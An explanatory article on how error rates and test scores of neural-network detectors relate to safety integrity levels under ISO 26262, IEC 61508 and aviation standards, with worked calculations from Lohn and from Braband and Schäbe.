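# From measured neural network dependability to safety integrity levels in cars and aircraft

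## Integrity levels and what can be measured about a neural network

A safety integrity level is a grade that engineers give to a safety function, such as a car's braking or an aircraft's flight control, based on the harm its failure would cause. The grade determines how strictly the developers must work and how much evidence they must produce before the product goes into service. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (lowest) to SIL 4 (highest). ISO 26262, which adapts that standard to road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Civil aviation's development assurance levels (DAL) run in the opposite direction, from A (strictest) to E (most lenient).

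Engineers devised these schemes for relays, circuit boards and hand-written code. Cars and, more tentatively, aircraft now use deep neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, to find pedestrians, lane markings or other aircraft in camera images. Tests of a network measure, for example, how many pedestrians in a thousand it misses or how much accuracy it loses in fog. A manufacturer that wants to use the network in a graded function must argue that these scores justify the grade. This is difficult, mostly because of what the grades mean.

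### How a car function gets its level

Under ISO 26262, engineers start from an "item", the vehicle-level system under examination. They list the ways it could malfunction and pair each malfunction with a driving situation. They then rate each pair, called a hazardous event, on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how often a vehicle is in that driving situation, though people often misread it as how often the malfunction occurs. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how hard it would be for the driver or others nearby to avoid the harm.

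Some of these ratings are based on data. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (2020) cites tables that relate vehicle speed and collision type to severity. It also cites a catalogue from the German car industry's association that lists driving situations with their exposure classes. Controllability ratings depend more on judgement.

A fixed table turns the three ratings into a level, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut, which is to add up the class numbers. A sum of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower, or a zero on any scale, gets no ASIL. The shortcut matches every cell of the full table printed in Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020). Of the table's 36 combinations, one earns a D, three a C, six a B and eight an A. The other half are "QM", for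 quality management, which means the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough. Every event rated above QM gets a safety goal, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains, and all later safety requirements on hardware and software derive from these goals.

An automatic emergency brake might react to an obstacle that is not there and brake fully at 130 km/h on a motorway. Manufacturers do their own ratings, so these are only illustrative. The severity is S3 because a lorry may hit the car from behind at high speed. The exposure is E4 because cars spend much of their time on motorways. The driver can hardly override the brake in time and the driver behind has a second or two to react, which suggests a controllability of C3. The three ratings add up to 10, so the safety goal "avoid unintended full braking at speed" is assigned ASIL D.

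Small changes in judgement can change the ASIL. An analyst who thinks that most following drivers would brake or swerve in time chooses C2, which gives ASIL C. An analyst who counts only the hours with another vehicle close behind chooses E3, which also gives ASIL C. Both changes together give ASIL B. This sensitivity is consistent with Lohn's list of typical examples, which puts some kinds of unwanted braking under D and others under C. A single piece of equipment can also carry several levels. In a dissertation on electromechanical brakes, Schrade found that such a system must guarantee gentle deceleration to ASIL D but hard deceleration generally only to lower levels, presumably because drivers seldom need it.

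The same split applies to a detector that feeds the brakes. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets one safety goal for missed obstacles (avoiding a collision) and another for false alarms (avoiding needless braking). Each goal has its own rating, anywhere from QM to ASIL D. Making the detector more sensitive usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, so it improves performance on the first goal and worsens it on the second, a trade-off that a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

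Automation raises the required integrity levels. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* generally rates controllability as C3 once the car drives itself without constant supervision (level 3 and above on the usual scale of driving automation), since the person inside may be unable to take over. A hazard rated S3 and E4 that an attentive driver could easily control therefore rises from ASIL B to ASIL D when that driver is absent, even if the equipment is the same.

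At no point in this procedure do analysts estimate how likely the equipment is to fail. They assume a failure and rate the circumstances around it. ISO 26262 also leaves the risk itself implicit, because it uses a predefined table where a more explicit method would compute probabilities. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that the ASIL combines the amount of risk reduction that a hazard requires with the trustworthiness that the protective measures must have. This combination is convenient for a brake controller but awkward for anyone with a measured error rate, because the ASIL has no obvious place to enter the number.

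### Aircraft and industrial plant

Aviation classifies failures only by how severe their consequences are. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines five classes. Failure conditions in the lowest class have no effect on safety. A minor failure condition slightly increases the crew's workload. A major one significantly reduces safety margins and may injure people. A hazardous one kills or seriously injures a small number of people, or leaves the crew unable to do its job reliably. A catastrophic one causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

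*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) maps these classes to software levels. Software that could cause a catastrophic condition is Level A, hazardous is B, major C, minor D, and no effect E. If a function can fail in several ways, the worst credible failure determines the level, according to guidance from DASA, Australia's defence aviation safety authority.

Each class also has a maximum average probability per flight hour: about 10⁻³ for a minor condition, 10⁻⁵ for a major one, 10⁻⁷ for a hazardous one and 10⁻⁹ for a catastrophic one. The last figure dates back to Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s assumed one severe accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to aircraft systems, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ for all system causes combined. They later assumed that an aircraft has no more than a hundred possible catastrophic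 conditions and divided the limit equally, leaving 10⁻⁹ for each. Rushby derives the same figure from the life of a fleet. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10⁷ hours. If each aircraft has ten systems with ten catastrophic conditions each, and none of these conditions should occur in the life of the fleet, each condition needs a rate of about 10⁻⁹.

Both derivations use round numbers, and the FAA accordingly treats the resulting figures as a supplement to engineering judgement. The figures apply only to causes that are "statistically controllable". A calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough by itself if experience indicates that the condition can happen, and no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable it is. A very low error rate therefore cannot by itself justify giving one component sole control of a function whose failure would be catastrophic.

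In IEC 61508, the required safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how much a safety function must reduce the risk from a plant or machine to make it tolerable. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 100 years without protection, and the operator can tolerate one burst in 50,000 years. The protection must cut the risk by a factor of 500, which puts it at SIL 2. For functions that act only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown, the levels are defined by the probability of a dangerous failure per demand: 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ for SIL 1, 10⁻³ to 10⁻² for SIL 2, 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for SIL 4. For functions in frequent or continuous use, they are defined by the rate of dangerous failures per hour: 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for SIL 1, 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ for SIL 2, 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ for SIL 3 and 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ for SIL 4.

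### Requiring a level and showing that a component meets it

In all these schemes the level is a requirement on a function, and engineers can set it before the component exists. The accuracy of a pedestrian detector does not change the ASIL of emergency braking. Measurements are later used as part of the evidence that the requirement is met. "An ASIL D chip" is shorthand for a chip whose development and evidence would support an ASIL D requirement in a suitable vehicle. If a network were moved from a motorway car to a delivery robot at walking pace, its test scores on the same images would stay the same, but the level it had to support would fall, perhaps to QM.

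Designers can also make a network acceptable without improving it, by lowering the requirement it has to meet. Lohn mentions confining autonomous vehicles to sunny, dry regions, which reduces their exposure to snow. ISO 26262 also allows designers to divide a high integrity level among independent redundant parts.

The type of failure determines what counts as evidence. A random failure occurs when hardware wears out or suffers a disturbance. A manufacturer cannot predict when a particular capacitor will fail, but can estimate the failure rate by running a thousand of them for ten thousand hours and counting the failures. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification, design or code. A program that mishandles 29 February will fail in every copy on that day and work correctly for years in between. Hours of successful operation therefore provide little evidence about such mistakes,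 and running a second copy of the program does not protect against them.

IEC 61508 therefore has separate requirements for random hardware failures and systematic failures, and a system has to meet both to claim a SIL. For random hardware failures, the developer calculates a rate. For systematic failures, the standard prescribes working methods that become stricter as the level rises. ISO 26262 similarly sets failure rates for hardware and recommends design and test methods for software according to the ASIL. Software is treated differently because the likelihood of an error in it "cannot be quantified in the same way as for random hardware failures", as Lohn quotes from DO-178C, the aviation guideline for airborne software. MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, also rules out using historical data to determine the failure probability of a single software function.

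The failure conditions come with rates, such as 10⁻⁹ per hour, but the software objectives attached to them all concern correctness, and developers meet more of them at the higher levels (66 at Level A against 28 at Level D in DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C). Rushby asked why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. His answer, which builds on earlier work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, is that the evidence supports a claim of possible perfection, meaning a chance that the software will never suffer a safety failure. The probability of failure is then the chance that the software is imperfect multiplied by the chance that imperfect software fails. If both are one in a thousand, the product is one in a million, far lower than testing alone would easily establish.

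This option is not available for most neural networks. A detector that missed even one pedestrian in its safety tests is certainly imperfect, so the first factor, the probability of imperfection, is 1, and the argument depends entirely on the second, the failure rate itself. Small networks with an exact specification may be an exception. In *Formal methods and software engineering for DL*, Hains, Jakobsson and Khmelevsky (2019) surveyed methods that can prove properties of such networks, but they also pointed out that image recognition lacks a well-defined safety specification to prove.

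The process-based approach has a good record with conventional software, but how much the levels contribute to it is unknown. According to *The Efficacy of DO-178B* (2014), more than 22,000 certified jets were then in service, and investigators had attributed no loss of a passenger aircraft to software failure. The paper found no public evidence of the defect rate that Level A achieves, or of any difference between the five levels. It also describes an Airbus A320 that overran the runway at Warsaw, where the software met its requirements but they proved unsafe in unforeseen conditions. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 were broadly similar.

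### Why the levels do not line up

The table below lists the levels with approximate hourly rates, following Lohn's compilation. For the SILs, it shows the upper edge of each band.

| Rate per hour, at most about | IEC 61508 | ISO 26262 | Aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | – | – | DAL A |
| 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | ASIL D | – |
| 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | ASIL B and C | DAL B |
| 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | ASIL A | – |
| 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | – | DAL C |
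| 10⁻³ | – | – | DAL D |
| No target | – | QM | DAL E |

These figures do not establish that ASIL D equals SIL 4 and falls just short of DAL A, because they measure different things. The automotive figures are targets for random hardware failures only (ISO 26262 has none for ASIL A, so that entry is a rough extrapolation). The SIL figures cover dangerous failures of a whole safety function, and the aviation figures cover a condition of the whole aircraft, whatever combination of failures causes it. Other comparisons, including many by suppliers, pair ASIL D with SIL 3, and ISO 26262 itself offers no conversion.

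Analysts assign DAL A, the top level for aircraft, on severity alone, whereas ASIL D, the top level for cars, also requires frequent exposure and a driver who cannot intervene. The worst accident that ASIL D has to cover is roughly the crash of a full passenger van, while DAL A has to cover the crash of an airliner. The number of failures also depends on fleet size. A million cars, each driven for 300 hours a year, would have about three failures a year at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour. Five thousand airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would experience a given catastrophic condition about once in 67 years at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

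Experts who compared the schemes in detail have disagreed about how deep the differences go. Hains and colleagues summarise a 2012 study by Blanquart and others, with specialists from six industries, which concluded that the levels are all instances of one consistent scheme. They also summarise work by Ledinot and others on what the levels require of software developers, which found that some discrepancies are matters of principle. The two findings are compatible, because the industries share an idea of what a level is for, but meeting one standard does not mean meeting another. A developer with evidence that a network meets ASIL D would have to redo much of the argument to use it in an aircraft.

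### What testers measure on a network

A deep neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the sum and passes the output to the next layer. The first layer might take in the pixels of an image, and the last might produce a box around a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.91. A training procedure sets the weights, of which there may be many millions, by adjusting them step by step until the network's outputs match the labels on a large set of examples. According to Hains and colleagues, the network's behaviour depends mostly on these weights, so engineers cannot verify it by following the flow of control through the code, as much conventional software testing does.

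A neural network can fail in a way that does not fit well into either random or systematic failures. Even when the chip works and the code has no mistakes, the network may overlook a pedestrian in a dark coat. Safety engineers call this a performance insufficiency. It resembles a systematic failure in that the same image normally produces the same miss. But images on the road vary endlessly, and a tester can estimate how often the network misses across many of them. This makes a network measurable in a way that ordinary software is not, and most attempts to link networks to integrity levels try to use this property.

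The measurements fall under dependability, the degree to which people can justifiably trust a system to deliver its service. Its classical attributes include reliability (continuing to work correctly), availability (being ready when needed), safety (not causing harm) and integrity, which here means freedom from improper alteration and is not directly related to integrity levels. Scores for neural networks relate to these attributes only indirectly. They most often measure four properties.

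Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on test examples that the network did not see in training. For a detector, testers usually split it into the share of real objects missed and the number of false alarms. Lohn used accuracy to show how far networks are from the required failure rates. The best image classifiers of 2020 still misclassified more than one image in a hundred, even when the test images came from the same collection as the training data. At ten images a second, a network would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to stay within one error per thousand hours, the loosest rate in aviation. This comparison is strict because it treats every wrong image as a failure of the whole function. A tracker that looks at many successive frames can absorb isolated errors, but the extra frames do not help if the network misses the same pedestrian in all of them.

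Robustness is how well a network's accuracy holds up when its input changes because of rain, blur, a partly hidden object or an adversarial perturbation, which is a small change computed to mislead the network. Lohn found that performance declined gradually as images became less like the training data, sometimes at a rate comparable to that of humans. In his view, networks were less reliable inside the boundary where they are widely believed to work well, and less fragile beyond it, where they are believed to collapse.

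A neural network is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the detections it reports with 90% confidence are correct. Testers measure this by grouping the outputs by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. An accurate network can still be badly calibrated, which matters when another part of the car acts on the confidence, for example by braking only above a threshold.

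The last property, coverage of the operational design domain, describes the tests more than the network. The domain is the set of conditions, such as road types, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work, and coverage is the extent to which the data include them. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) proposed an early way to compute it. Its example has three kinds of weather, three road surfaces and two road shapes. The metric counts pairs of conditions because the number of full combinations becomes too large in realistic cases. There are nine pairs of weather and surface, six of weather and shape, and six of surface and shape, for a total of 21. One image of a sunny, straight stone road and one of a rainy, curvy tarmac road cover six of the 21 pairs, a score of 0.29. A third image, of a curvy mud road in cloudy weather,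 raises the score to 0.43.

One image is enough to fill a cell, so nine well-chosen images would give full coverage in this example. Full coverage indicates that the developers have not forgotten any pair of conditions, but it does not measure how often the network errs under any of them.

Coverage was one of eight metrics in that paper, which Cheng and colleagues grouped under robustness, interpretability, completeness and correctness. None measured calibration. For robustness, they applied several kinds of distortion to each image, recorded the largest drop in confidence and averaged these drops over the test set. For one image of a car, confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.69. Another metric measured whether the network relied on the right part of the image. For one pedestrian, only five of the nine most influential spots lay on the body. A third weighted errors by how dangerous they were, with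 the heaviest penalty for mistaking a pedestrian for empty background. This weighting is the closest the paper comes to a hazard analysis, but the plus signs it uses to grade danger are not linked to the severity classes of ISO 26262.

Cheng and colleagues started from the ISO 26262 requirement that every safety-relevant component, including a neural network, demonstrably satisfy its safety goals. They hoped that a validated set of metrics would become the basis of new safety processes, but they set no threshold for any of their eight metrics, and no standard has since specified which score corresponds to which integrity level. ISO 21448, the automotive standard for performance insufficiencies, comes closest because it requires a quantitative acceptance criterion for each hazard, but it leaves the developer to choose the number. For evaluating risk, *Risk Management Core* observes, it mostly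 refers back to ISO 26262. A developer whose detector misses one pedestrian in a hundred must therefore work out independently how often the rest of the car would fail to correct such a miss, and how often an uncorrected miss would hurt someone.

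## Giving a classifier's errors a share of the failure budget

The quickest way to relate a test score to an integrity level is to treat the error rate as a failure rate and look it up in the standard's table. Lohn did this in 2020 with results from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a network must name the object in a photograph. The best networks at the time were right on their first guess (top-1 accuracy) for nearly 90% of photographs, and had the right name among their five best guesses (top-5 accuracy) for all but a few percent.

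If each photograph counts as one demand on a safety function, a top-5 error rate of a few per cent falls in the SIL 1 band of IEC 61508, which runs from 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ failures per demand. A top-1 error rate of about 12% is too high for any SIL. These error rates compare much worse with the limits for functions in continuous use, which are in failures per hour, because a camera takes many images in an hour.

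### From errors per image to failures per hour

At ten images a second, a network classifies 36,000 images an hour and 36 million in 1,000 hours. One error in those 1,000 hours means an error rate of 1 in 36 million, or 2.8 × 10⁻⁸, which is how Lohn arrived at a required accuracy of 0.99999997 for the loosest rate in aviation. SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, so the error rate could be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰. For 10⁻⁸ per hour, the figure that Lohn's compilation pairs with ASIL D, it could be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹³. Lohn also calculated that a network with the top-1 error rates of 2020 could meet the loosest aviation rate only if it classified no more than one image every 100 hours.

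ImageNet error has fallen since then, but not by much on this scale. Google's CoCa model got about 9% of the test images wrong in 2022, compared with roughly 12% for the leaders of 2020. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the benchmark's own labels, so ImageNet could never confirm an error rate near 10⁻⁸. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues at the train maker Alstom report in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy, and that railways still use AI only in functions that are not critical to safety.

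### Images unlike the training data

Lohn thought a second problem was more important. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, but a camera in service will also capture out-of-distribution inputs, images unlike any in that collection. To see how fast accuracy falls, Lohn degraded 1,000 random ImageNet photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each. The ten ways were three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise, darkening, brightening, one large patch hiding part of the image, and many small patches hiding about the same area. Lohn then ran five well-known networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, InceptionV3, Xception and ResNet-50) on the degraded copies without retraining them.

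How accuracy declined depended on the disturbance. Under Gaussian blur, it fell roughly in a straight line and then levelled off far above chance. In all five networks, many small patches, which resemble falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch did. The two VGG networks were fairly steady when the brightness changed, while Inception did badly with brightness changes but comparatively well with noise. A network's good score under one disturbance is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform under another.

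The experiment supports Lohn's view that networks degrade gradually, but a test on 1,000 images can detect only large increases in the error rate. If light rain raised the rate from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵, such a test would not detect the change, even though the function would drop by about three integrity levels.

Lohn based the comparison with humans partly on published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognition system, and ran no tests on people. On clean audiobook recordings, the system got 5.2% of the words wrong and human transcribers got 5.8% wrong. On recordings with real background noise, the system got 21.6% wrong and the humans got 11.8% wrong. Lohn called the two declines in accuracy comparable in magnitude, though the system's error rate quadrupled while the humans' doubled.

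How much the decline matters to a safety argument depends on how often the difficult conditions occur. Suppose a network errs on 20% of images in heavy snow and 1% of its images show heavy snow. Those images alone produce two errors per thousand images overall. Lohn therefore suggested a third kind of SIL, alongside those per demand and per hour. Certifiers would define grades of distance from the training data, ranging from "In-Distribution" to "Very Far OOD", estimate how often each grade occurs, and set a required performance for each. There is no agreed measure of that distance, and Lohn expected the grades to be qualitative, like the severity and exposure classes in ISO 26262.

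Lohn saw only limited value in detecting unfamiliar inputs and handing over control instead. This works where a driver or another sensor can take over, but a car without a steering wheel still has to brake, swerve or carry on when the camera image is unfamiliar.

### Counting hazardous events instead of images

Lohn's strict conversion needs two corrections. Most errors endanger nobody, because the object that the network missed was on the pavement or far away. Errors also come in runs, so twenty wrong images in a row may be a single missed pedestrian. With both corrections, the hourly rate of hazardous failures is

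λ = 3600 × f × p × h / L

where f is the number of images per second, p is the error rate per image, L is the average number of images in a run of errors, and h is the share of runs that end in a hazardous failure of the whole function.

Suppose a network classifies ten images a second with an error rate of 1%, its errors come in runs of 20 images (two seconds), and one run in 10,000 is hazardous. It makes 360 errors an hour, in 18 runs, so λ is 1.8 × 10⁻³ per hour. This is 200,000 times lower than the raw error count, but still nearly twice the loosest aviation rate and 180 times the SIL 1 limit. To reach 10⁻⁸ per hour with the same L and h, the error rate would have to fall to 5.6 × 10⁻⁸. With these corrections, the accuracy that Lohn calculated for the loosest aviation rate would be enough for the strictest automotive rate.

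Runs of errors also make a tracker less effective. Suppose a tracker can bridge gaps of up to nine frames, so that the car loses a pedestrian only after ten misses in a row. If misses were independent and the error rate were 1%, the probability that nine more misses follow a first one would be 10⁻¹⁸, and the tracker would bridge almost every gap. If each miss instead has a 95% chance of being followed by another, so that runs last 20 frames on average, the probability is 0.95⁹, or 63%, and the tracker removes only about a third of the runs. A developer who divides by L to count fewer events cannot also assume independence when calculating what the tracker catches.

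The value of h is the weakest part of the calculation. It depends on the road, the other sensors and the brakes as well as on the network, so it cannot be measured from test images alone, yet halving it improves the result exactly as much as halving the error rate. The error rate and h may also be correlated. Darkness and rain make pedestrians harder for the camera to detect, and they make a miss more dangerous because the driver sees less and the car takes longer to stop. An h averaged over all conditions would then be too low for the conditions in which most misses happen.

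### Reserving part of the limit for the network

Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the failure probability that a SIL allows and reserve part of it for the network's mistakes. Braband works for Siemens Mobility, which makes trains and signalling, and Schäbe for the testing company TÜV Rheinland. They argue that a network can have a SIL requirement like any other system, because analysts set a SIL without looking inside the control system, and that only the way of showing that it meets the requirement has to change.

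Braband and Schäbe compare machine learning to fitting a line through points. A fitted line has an error, which statisticians can bound if certain conditions hold. They illustrate the conditions with Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets from 1973 whose usual summary statistics agree to two decimal places. Plots show that only one is an ordinary scatter around a line. Another follows a curve, a third has an outlier, and in the fourth a single remote point determines the slope. The summary statistics are therefore informative only if the type of model is right, the data are representative and someone has dealt with the outliers. A network trained on images has to satisfy the same conditions, but nobody can check them by looking at a plot.

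If the conditions hold, the system is statistically predictable, so an assessor can calculate the probability that it will make a wrong decision. Braband and Schäbe propose counting this probability as a contribution to random dangerous failures, alongside the contribution from the hardware.

Their worked example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measured number X. For left objects, X follows a normal distribution with mean m_L and standard deviation σ_L, and right objects have their own mean and standard deviation, m_R and σ_R. The classifier answers "left" if X is at most a threshold z, and "right" otherwise. Suppose that the dangerous mistake is to call a left object "right". Its probability is

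α = 1 − Φ((z − m_L)/σ_L)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The opposite mistake has the probability β = Φ((z − m_R)/σ_R). Raising z makes the dangerous mistake rarer and the harmless one more common.

The true means and standard deviations are unknown, so the classifier has to learn them from n sample objects of each kind. Braband and Schäbe replace each estimate with a confidence bound, a value that the true one exceeds only with a small probability γ. If the sample of left objects has mean m and standard deviation s, the bounds are

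- for the mean, m + t·s/√n
- for the standard deviation, s·√((n − 1)/χ²)

where t and χ² are standard table values that depend on n and γ. The paper is inconsistent about the means. Its text asks for the values that make misclassification more likely, which are an upper bound for m_L and a lower bound for m_R, but its formulas (12) and (13) give the opposite. The calculation here uses the unfavourable bounds, as the text intends.

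Each of the two bounds for left objects has a probability γ of being wrong, so Braband and Schäbe count α + 2γ against the failure budget. In effect, they assume that every demand fails if a bound is wrong. SIL 1 allows a failure probability of 0.1 per demand. They give 0.05 to the hardware and 0.05 to the algorithm, for which they set α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125.

With 30 samples, t is 2.36, so the bound for the mean lies 0.43 standard deviations above the sample mean. The bound for the standard deviation is 1.41 times the measured one. An α of 0.025 puts the threshold 1.96 standard deviations above the mean, so z has to lie 0.43 + 1.96 × 1.41 = 3.19 measured standard deviations above the sample mean. If the parameters were known exactly, 1.96 would be enough, but a larger margin is needed because they are estimated from only 30 objects.

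Braband and Schäbe leave the SIL 4 calculation to the reader. The limit for SIL 4 is 0.0001. In the same proportions, the hardware gets 0.00005, α is 0.000025 and γ is 0.0000125. The table shows where the threshold then has to be. In the last column, right objects have the same spread as left objects and a mean six standard deviations higher, so the two groups hardly overlap.

| Samples of each kind | Threshold at SIL 1 | Threshold at SIL 4 | Right objects called "left" at SIL 4 |
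|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.19 | 9.05 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 2.56 | 6.12 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 2.13 | 4.61 | 8% |
| Parameters known | 1.96 | 4.06 | 2.6% |

With 30 samples, the classifier meets SIL 4 only by labelling almost everything "left", which makes it safe but useless. With a thousand samples, it performs close to the best the problem allows. At SIL 1, 30 samples are enough to keep the rate of harmless mistakes below 1%. Using the paper's printed formula (12) for the mean would lower the SIL 4 threshold for 30 samples from 9.05 to 7.22, making the classifier look safer than the data justify.

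These limits are per demand, so the number of images per second does not affect the calculation. For a function in continuous use, the network's share would need an hourly conversion like the one above. With the same illustrative values for runs and hazards, half of the SIL 1 limit (5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour) corresponds to an error rate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, or one wrong image in 36,000.

### How much the normal distribution contributes

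The left/right calculation uses 1,000 samples to support a claim about events with a probability of 0.000025, although a sample that size would probably contain none. It can do this because it assumes that the tail of the distribution, where there is no data, has the shape of a normal curve. A later paper, *The application of artificial intelligence in railway technology for safety-relevant applications* (Braband and Schäbe, 2022), describes a test that assumes nothing about the distribution. If a classifier gets n representative test cases right and none wrong, its error probability is at most 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing an error probability of at most 0.00005 this way takes 60,000 error-free cases.

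The result is very sensitive to that assumption. With known parameters, the SIL 4 threshold is 4.06 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal distribution has 0.000025 of its probability beyond that point. Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation, looks similar near the centre but has heavier tails, with 0.0017 beyond the same point. That is nearly 70 times as much and 17 times the SIL 4 limit, which would put the classifier in the SIL 2 band. A sample of 30 objects would often be too small to show which of the two distributions it came from.

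Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because they chose the true model and therefore know it. The inputs to a pedestrian detector have hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and no physical law specifies how the network's scores are distributed in the dark. The method shows how to calculate once such a model exists, but nobody has one for deep networks.

Adding γ to α is also open to question. Braband and Schäbe note that it requires a Bayesian interpretation, in which probability can express uncertainty about a fixed quantity. A hardware failure affects one unit at a time, but a wrong confidence bound affects every unit sold with that classifier, throughout its use. The sum α + 2γ is a reasonable average over many development projects, but each manufacturer has only one, and at SIL 1 the chance that its whole fleet is worse than α can be as high as 2.5%.

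### Are a network's errors random?

The budget for random failures covers a network's errors only if they count as random. Many safety engineers would call them systematic, because the same image normally produces the same error in every copy of the network, and would therefore apply the standards' graded rules for development methods instead.

Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that those rules for choosing methods can hardly be adopted for machine learning. They instead propose assurance cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a particular system is safe enough. If they are right, a low error rate meets at most the part of a SIL requirement that covers random failures, leaving the part that covers systematic failures unaddressed.

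Braband and Schäbe raise this objection themselves in their 2022 paper. They accept that an error found in validation will recur when the same data recur, and probably when similar data do, and that it could be called a systematic error. They ask whether an operator may put a system into service knowing that it reacts wrongly to certain inputs, or must exclude those inputs and everything close to them. One could instead demand error-free validation, but they reply that this would cause trouble as soon as an error turned up in later trials or in service. They therefore think people will probably have to tolerate some errors and a certain rate of hazards.

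This reply is practical but does not show that the errors are random. The 2022 paper also describes the AI as "not deterministic", which is hard to reconcile with its decision to consider only systems that stay unchanged after training. A better defence is that the randomness comes from the inputs, since the operator cannot predict which images will come. Inputs to ordinary software are also unpredictable, yet the standards do not let its developers use a failure rate, so this defence depends on a network's errors being frequent enough to count.

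Even then, the rate differs from a capacitor's failure rate. It depends on both the network and its environment, so it changes when the environment does, even though nothing in the network has broken. Braband and Schäbe therefore include an unchanging operating environment among their minimum requirements. As with conventional software, adding a second copy of the network doesn't protect against its errors either.

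The 2022 paper keeps the budget and divides the safety case into two parts. The first covers the hardware and the software that runs the network. Braband and Schäbe expect this part to be relatively easy because the software only evaluates a fairly simple formula. The second covers the wrong decisions of a correctly running network, which receive a share of the tolerable failure rate. For a low level such as SIL 1, tests or operating experience may be enough to show that the network stays within this share. For higher levels, the required rates are too low to demonstrate by testing, so the developer needs an analytical model of how the data arise. Braband and Schäbe think this may be feasible for sensor data with a known physical structure, and more feasible with methods that are easier to explain than neural networks, such as support vector machines. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023)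 also treat a trained network's error as a statistical quantity in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, with obstacle detection for autonomous freight trains as their example.

### The entry on AI in IEC 61508

IEC 61508 appears to rule out the whole approach at higher levels. Part 3, which covers software, grades techniques by SIL. Braband and Schäbe report that the 2010 edition marks "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as NR ("not recommended") for SIL 2 to SIL 4. It gives the same mark to dynamic reconfiguration, in which a system rearranges itself during operation.

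The explanation in Part 7 shows that the entry covers only AI that predicts faults, corrects them and supports maintenance and supervision. Braband and Schäbe take the concern to be that a control system that repairs itself in this way becomes unpredictable. In their view, the entry does not apply to a network that recognises signals, because such a network is part of the normal function and does not react to faults in the control system. The wording supports them. But this reading gives a developer little help, because it leaves the standard with no graded list of methods for a trained classifier, and an assessor has nothing to check the classifier against.

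The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes the standard, closed voting on the third edition on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC (2026), the scope of Part 1 now clarifies the position of artificial intelligence using "software technology classes", which correspond to classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. Class I is AI that developers can build and check under existing safety standards, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods.

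The 2025 draft of that scope, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3*, applied the standard to class I, and to class II together with ISO/IEC TS 22440. For class III, it stated only that the SIL concept can apply to the hardware that runs the algorithm. A deep network for image recognition would presumably be in class II at best, so its developer would also need ISO/IEC TS 22440.

The new edition does not seem to resolve the old entry on AI for fault correction, since none of the ten significant changes that IEC (2026) lists for Part 3 concerns it. The 2010 text remains in force until the new edition is published.

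The use of statistics for software in general is also unsettled. In 2022 the chair of a German standards committee wrote in a mailing-list post, *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*, that practically everyone considered the standard's annex on the subject insufficient, but that people disagreed a lot about what to add. A German group set up in 2016 to work on it had broken up. IEC has since revised the annex for the third edition, adding new wording, explanations and examples. Braband and Schäbe's proposal therefore depends on a kind of argument that the standard's experts have not agreed on even for conventional programs, where the questions are simpler.

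### An open challenge

Braband and Schäbe ended their 2020 paper with a problem for other researchers. A researcher receives a set of points in a plane, each belonging to one of two classes, and has some choice over how many. The process that generated the points is unknown, and the classification is safety-related with a given SIL. The researcher may use any method, including a neural network, but must state the assumptions under which a safety argument would satisfy a recognised standard such as IEC 61508, and explain how to check those assumptions in practice. They argue that if nobody can do this in two dimensions, at least some classes of AI algorithm are unusable for safety functions. A solution might extend to more dimensions.

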